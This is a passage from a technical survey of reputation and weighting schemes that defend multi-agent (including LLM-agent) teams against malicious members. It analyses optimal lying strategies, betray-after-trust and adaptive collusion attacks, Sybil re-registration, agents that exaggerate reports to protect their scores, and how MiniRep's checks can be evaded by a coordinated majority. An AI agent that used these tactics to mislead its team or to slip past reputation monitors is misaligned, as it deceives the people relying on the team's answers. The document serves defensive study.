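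Scores that average past accuracy are much easier to exploit in this way, because easy tasks count toward the score. With Beta scores, constant liars lose their majority of the weight within a round if all agents are new. If every agent first gets 100 easy tasks right, the liars keep their majority for about 67 rounds, and after 1,000 easy tasks they keep it for about 667.

Forgetting also lets an adversary regain weight without outperforming honest agents. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, the difference between two agents' total losses shrinks by 1% per round, even when both are right. Suppose an adversary starts level with an honest agent, lies for 20 rounds and then matches the honest agent's accuracy for 200. At η = 0.1, its score falls to about 26% of the honest agent's and then recovers to 83%. Without forgetting, it would fall to 22% and stay there.

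The three adversaries can exploit forgetting for as long as the team exists. They hold more than half of the weight as long as each has made at most about 4 more errors than each honest agent. Forgetting removes 1% of that difference per round, or 0.04 errors, while a lie adds 0.75. If they otherwise match the honest agents' accuracy, they can therefore force a wrong answer about once every 18 or 19 rounds. With a permanent record, they could do so only six times in total. In general, they can tell as many lies per memory span as fit in one crossover time, and a factor of 0.99 gives a memory span of 100 rounds.

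### The best attack on multiplicative weights

*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) looks for the strategy that does the most harm. It uses the same model as Bayraktar and colleagues, in which an honest expert is right with probability μ and a malicious expert knows every answer.

Etesami and colleagues first consider a malicious expert that must fix its whole sequence of lies and truths before the first round. The distribution of the expert's final weight depends only on how many lies and truths it tells, not on their order. The order does affect the total loss, because a lie does more harm when the liar has more weight. This makes the exact optimum hard to find, but they prove that lying in every round comes close. Over *N* rounds, the ratio of the loss from the best fixed plan to the loss from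 constant lying is 1 plus a term of order √(ln *N* / *N*), which approaches zero as *N* grows.

Etesami and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is not robust, since a naive liar does almost as much harm as a sophisticated one. But the same theorem can be read more reassuringly, because constant lying adds only a fixed number of errors to the honest expert's own, however long the game lasts. Their formula gives about 7.2 extra errors at η = 0.1 and about one at η = 1. If no fixed plan does much more harm than constant lying, then none can raise the long-run average loss above 1 − μ, the honest expert's own average loss.

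One proposed plan for games of limited length resembles build-up and betrayal. In the first half, the malicious expert mixes lies and truths so that its error rate equals the honest expert's. If the honest expert is right 75% of the time (μ = 0.75), the malicious expert repeatedly tells one lie followed by three truths. In the second half, it always lies. In games of 10 to 26 rounds, where the best plan could be computed exactly, this plan came very close to it and sometimes matched it.

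An expert that reacts to what has happened so far can exploit the rule more effectively than one that follows a fixed plan. Its best move depends only on its current weight and the number of rounds left, and the weight depends only on how many disagreements each expert has won. The number of possible weights so grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and a computer can find the best strategy in about *N*³ steps. In simulations, the advantage over fixed plans grew as the game went on.

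Bayraktar and colleagues put limits on that advantage. The long-run average loss can stay above 1 − μ but can't exceed 1 − μ². The upper limit corresponds to an expert that holds all the weight whenever it lies and none whenever it tells the truth. It would lie in a fraction 1 − μ of rounds, and the system would be wrong in all of them. In the other rounds, the system would follow the honest expert and be wrong with probability 1 − μ. The total loss would be (1 − μ) + μ(1 − μ) = 1 − μ².

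Moderate learning rates keep the weight from swinging that far. Bayraktar and colleagues write that the algorithm "cannot resist the corruption of malicious experts", but the regret bound limits the long-run extra loss to η/8 per round. At η = 0.1, that limit is 1.25 percentage points, whatever strategy the agents use.

With their decreasing learning rate, which they call asymptotically optimal, and scores recomputed from total losses, the extra loss over *N* rounds is at most

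2√(*N* ln(2)/2) + √(ln(2)/8)

This comes to about 12 errors in 100 rounds, 37 in 1,000 and 118 in 10,000. The extra loss per round shrinks towards zero, but slowly. For a constant rate of 0.1, the limits are 8, 19 and 132 errors, so the falling rate has the better guarantee only in games of several thousand rounds. In runs of 100 questions, like those in most published experiments, a designer has little reason to prefer the falling rate.

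Both papers prove their bounds for a single malicious expert. Three adversaries that always give the same answer behave like one expert that starts with 60% of the weight, so the results apply to them fairly well. Etesami and colleagues also simulated four honest experts against one adversary. One honest expert with the four's combined weight approximated them well when they were equally accurate, but less well when their accuracies ranged from 30% to 70%.

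The assumption that the adversary knows every answer matters more. Etesami and colleagues show that an expert with no information about the outcomes can do no better than toss a coin in each round. A language model falls between these two cases because it can solve some problems but not others. On those it can't solve, it can't earn a lead or guarantee that its intended lie is false.

### Many names, new names

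If every new agent starts with the same score, an attacker can gain weight by registering more agents. An attacker that registers 30 agents alongside two honest ones starts with 94% of the weight. Exponential weights handle this fairly well as long as names are permanent, because doubling the number of liars adds only about 9 rounds to the crossover time at η = 0.1 and a loss gap of 0.75.

Adversaries can do more damage by returning under new names. If the three adversaries do this every five rounds, each time with a score equal to an honest agent's, they keep their majority of the weight and the team is wrong in every round. Giving newcomers a fixed score of 1 is even worse, because exponential weights only lower scores. An honest agent with 25 errors in 100 rounds has a score of 0.08 at η = 0.1, so a newcomer would count twelve times as much.

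The obvious defense is to give newcomers a low starting score. If a newcomer starts with 1% of an established honest agent's score, it takes 200 new liars to match two such agents. But this also holds back honest newcomers. At η = 0.1, a newcomer that is right 90% of the time needs about 307 rounds to reach the score of an established agent that is right 75% of the time. A newcomer that is only as accurate as the established agents stays at 1% of their score indefinitely.

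Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami worked out this trade-off for recommender systems. Their Influence Limiter, from 2007, predicts whether a person will like an item from other people's ratings, which it takes into account one at a time. Each rater has a reputation *R*, which starts close to zero. When a rating suggests a new prediction, the system moves only a fraction of the way towards it. The fraction is *R*, or 1 if *R* is larger than 1. Once the person's own opinion of the item is known, the rater's reputation changes by

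fraction × (loss of the previous prediction − loss of the suggested prediction)

For a convex loss between 0 and 1, such as squared error, the actual prediction improves by at least this amount. If a rating makes the prediction worse, the rater's reputation falls by at least as much as the harm done. Reputations never drop below zero, so a rater's total harm can't exceed its starting reputation plus any good it has done before. If *n* false identities start at *R*₀ each, their combined net harm is at most *n* × *R*₀. The same limit applies to an attacker that builds up a reputation and then betrays the system.

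To limit 1,000 identities to one unit of harm in total, the equivalent of a single completely wrong prediction, each must start with a reputation of 0.001. If each of a useful rater's ratings would reduce the loss by 0.1, its reputation rises by 10% per item and reaches full influence after 73 items. For the same limit on a million identities, it takes 145 items. Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that any system that limits *n* identities to *c* units of harm must discard an amount of useful information from each honest rater that grows with log(*n*/*c*).

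DSybil, which Haifeng Yu and four co-authors presented in 2009, also has a logarithmic guarantee. An attacker may cast up to *M* false votes for any item, and the number of bad recommendations a user receives is at most of order

*D* × log *M*

Here *D* is the number of honest voters with similar taste whose votes are enough to cover a large share of the good items. *D* tends to be small because a few people cast very many votes. Yu's team also proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

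DSybil gives voters no new trust for supporting an item that already had enough support from trusted voters. This stops false identities from earning trust by voting for items that everyone knows are good. Honest newcomers that vote for the same items also earn nothing, and have to wait for cases where their votes are needed. A team of agents could do the same by raising a score only when the team would otherwise have been wrong. That would suit a team that often fails, but new members of a successful team would rarely get a chance to earn trust.

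### Agents that protect their own score

Even an agent that isn't hostile may distort its answers to raise its score, because the system gives more work to agents with high scores. Suppose agents report probabilities, and one believes the answer to a yes/no question is "yes" with probability 0.6. If its loss is the distance between its report and the truth (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), reporting 0.6 gives an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. Reporting 1 gives an expected loss of only 0.4, so the agent does best to exaggerate.

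With squared error, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.24 and the exaggerated one 0.4. A loss is called proper if the honest report is always best. Tim Roughgarden and Okke Schrijvers studied such selfish experts in 2017, assuming that each tries to maximize its weight in the next round. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) summarizes their results. Under the linear update, which multiplies a weight by 1 − η × loss, experts do best by reporting honestly if the loss is proper. With absolute distance as the loss, however, no algorithm in a broad class of weight-based algorithms can guarantee an average loss close to that of the expert with the best beliefs.

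Exponential weights are not quite truthful even with a proper loss, because the exponential distorts the expected score. With squared error, an agent whose belief is 0.75 maximizes its expected score by reporting 0.76 at η = 0.1 and 0.86 at η = 1. At moderate rates the distortion is too small to matter much. This agrees with a 2021 result, cited by Mortazavi and colleagues, that the rule is approximately truthful.

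If agents care about their share of the weight and not the raw score, the linear update also stops being truthful, because the sum of all weights depends on the outcome. Rupert Freeman and colleagues solved this in 2020 with a rule derived from a betting scheme:

new share = old share × [ 1 − η × (agent's loss − team's average loss) ]

The shares still sum to 1, so no rescaling is needed. An agent's new share falls linearly as its own loss rises, so the report that minimizes its expected loss also maximizes its expected share. The rule sacrifices very little performance for this. On the example team at η = 0.1, with average losses, the honest pair pulls ahead after six rounds, as it does under exponential weights. Freeman and colleagues proved that the rule's extra loss is of order √(*T* ln *N*), which matches the best possible rate for honest experts.

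The extra loss may be larger when the system asks only one agent per task. Freeman and colleagues adapted their rule to this case under the name WSU-UX. It divides an observed loss by the probability of having asked that agent, which makes the estimates correct on average, and it occasionally picks agents at random. They could only prove that the extra loss is at most of order *T*^(2/3), although the method performed well in their experiments. Mortazavi and colleagues show that no better proof could lower this bound. For any setting of the method's two parameters and any sufficiently long run, they construct a sequence of losses that produces an extra loss of that order. In this sequence, the estimates for the best agent are extremely noisy for a large part of the run.

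Ordinary methods for honest experts achieve √*T*. Ignoring constants, that is 100 for 10,000 rounds, compared with 464 for the truthful rule. Mortazavi and colleagues leave open whether a different truthful rule could reach √*T*, but they note that requiring exact truthfulness leaves few alternatives.

All these rules assume that agents look only one round ahead and that outcomes eventually reveal the truth. If the system grades answers by agreement with the team, an agent that wants a high score does best to report what it expects the team to say, even with a proper loss. Rules that reward truthful reports also don't deter an adversary that cares more about making the team answer wrongly than about its own score.

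### Checking the current answer as well as the record

A score based only on past behavior can't stop the first lie from an agent with a good record. MiniRep, the system of Zhang and colleagues, therefore examines all new answers before combining them. It considers the support among other agents and the small language model's judgment, both mentioned earlier, and uses a second, much smaller network to check for signs of manipulation, such as attempts to override instructions or false claims that everyone agrees.

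The agent's historical weight is then multiplied by

exp( 3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk )

An answer with no risk whose quality is 0.3 below the median keeps 41% of its agent's weight. If the system blocks an answer, the risk is at least 0.9 and a further penalty divides the weight by 100, so a good record no longer helps. The system then updates the agent's record, moving recent quality 30% of the way towards a worse result but only 8% of the way towards a better one. A flagged agent remains restricted for at least three tasks.

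MiniRep also caps the combined weight of agents that run on the same model. A group of *m* agents can have at most 1 + 0.15 × (√*m* − 1) times the weight of its strongest member. Three equal agents therefore get at most 1.11 votes together, and ten get at most 1.32, so an attacker gains almost nothing by adding copies of one model. The cap works only if the system can identify which model each agent uses. It can also hurt honest agents. If the honest pair in the example shared a model and the three adversaries ran on three different ones, the honest share of the starting weight would fall from 40% to 26%.

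Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks on teams of ten agents, three of them malicious. The teams worked on 100 tasks from each of three datasets: competition mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval Pro) and labelling the emotions in a text (GoEmotions).

| Attack | What the malicious agents do |
|---|---|
| Random coordinated | All give the same randomly chosen wrong answer |
| Optimized coordinated | Search for the wrong answer likely to do the most harm |
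| Diverse collusion | Give different arguments for the same wrong conclusion |
| On-off | Behave well for 30 tasks, then attack in every task |
| Adaptive | Behave well for 30 tasks, then attack with only some of the agents at a time |
| Arithmetic operator | Change one operation in an otherwise honest answer |
| Boundary value | Change one limit or constant in an otherwise honest answer |

Each attack ran with four mixes of stronger and weaker models and four choices of which agents were malicious, for 112 conditions per dataset. The agents did not debate, and every method received the same stored answers, so the results differ only because of how the methods chose and combined those answers. The seven baselines were an equal vote of all ten agents, an equal vote of seven random agents, a moving average of past quality, Beta scores, EigenTrust, TrueSkill (a rating system for online games)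 and the score from an open-source project called Babylon. The table gives average scores in percent, with the best baseline for each case.

| Task and measure | MiniRep, no attack | Best baseline, no attack | MiniRep, attacked | Best baseline, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, accuracy | 66.75 | 59.25 (equal vote) | 61.95 | 54.37 (Beta) |
| HumanEval Pro, programs that pass all tests | 77.75 | 79.50 (equal vote) | 78.15 | 77.92 (EigenTrust) |
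| GoEmotions, exact match | 21.75 | 21.50 (Beta) | 21.16 | 19.59 (Beta) |
| GoEmotions, partial credit | 34.42 | 36.42 (equal vote) | 33.94 | 34.87 (Beta) |

MiniRep clearly succeeds only on MATH, where it beat every baseline in 84 of the 112 conditions, including all 28 with seven stronger and three weaker agents. With only weak models, it scored 35.7%, slightly less than Beta. Attacks lowered MiniRep's score on MATH by 4.8 points and Beta's by 0.9, but MiniRep was already 11.5 points ahead when nobody attacked, so its main strength seems to be picking good answers from an uneven team.

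In the on-off attack, agents earn trust and then betray it. In one set of programming runs where the malicious agents used some of the strongest models, the equal vote solved 45% of the tasks, TrueSkill 51%, Beta 75%, EigenTrust 78% and MiniRep 81%. Checking the current answer helped, but plain track records recovered most of the loss after the agents turned. Across the eight on-off and adaptive conditions that Zhang and colleagues highlight for this team, MiniRep beat the best baseline in five, tied in two and lost one. The adaptive attack used MiniRep's own scores to choose its active agents, which should, if anything, have favored the baselines.

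MiniRep's detector flagged only about 35% of the malicious answers on MATH and about 10% on HumanEval Pro, so recognizing attackers does not explain these results. Malicious answers entered the final vote in 51% of the attacked MATH tasks, compared with 31% under Beta, but when they did, they determined the result in only 26% of cases, compared with 41% under Beta. Zhang and colleagues did not run MiniRep without its learned checks, so the experiments don't separate the effect of the checks from that of the reputation.

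The comparison with EigenTrust is also weaker evidence than it appears. In the version used here, all raters share the same feedback and there are no trusted peers, which EigenTrust's inventors considered essential. The baselines do not include exponential weights.

Zhang and colleagues call their figures "descriptive point estimates". The 112 conditions reuse the same 100 tasks, so winning 84 of them is much weaker evidence than 84 wins in independent experiments. The 7.6-point lead on MATH is seven or eight problems out of 100.

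The experiments also don't include an adversary majority, and several parts of the design depend on an honest one. MiniRep flags at most three suspicious answers out of ten, a limit that Zhang and colleagues set to match the number of malicious agents. It then lets seven agents vote, the same as the number of honest agents. If six of the ten were malicious, at least three would escape the flags and at least three would be among the seven voters. Support from other agents raises an answer's quality score, and the model that judges correctness also receives the number of agents that agree. An answer with strong enough agreement and no sign of manipulation can't be flagged on that model's judgment alone. With three malicious agents, this exception protects correct answers from the model's mistakes, but a large coordinated majority running on different models could use it to protect a false answer.
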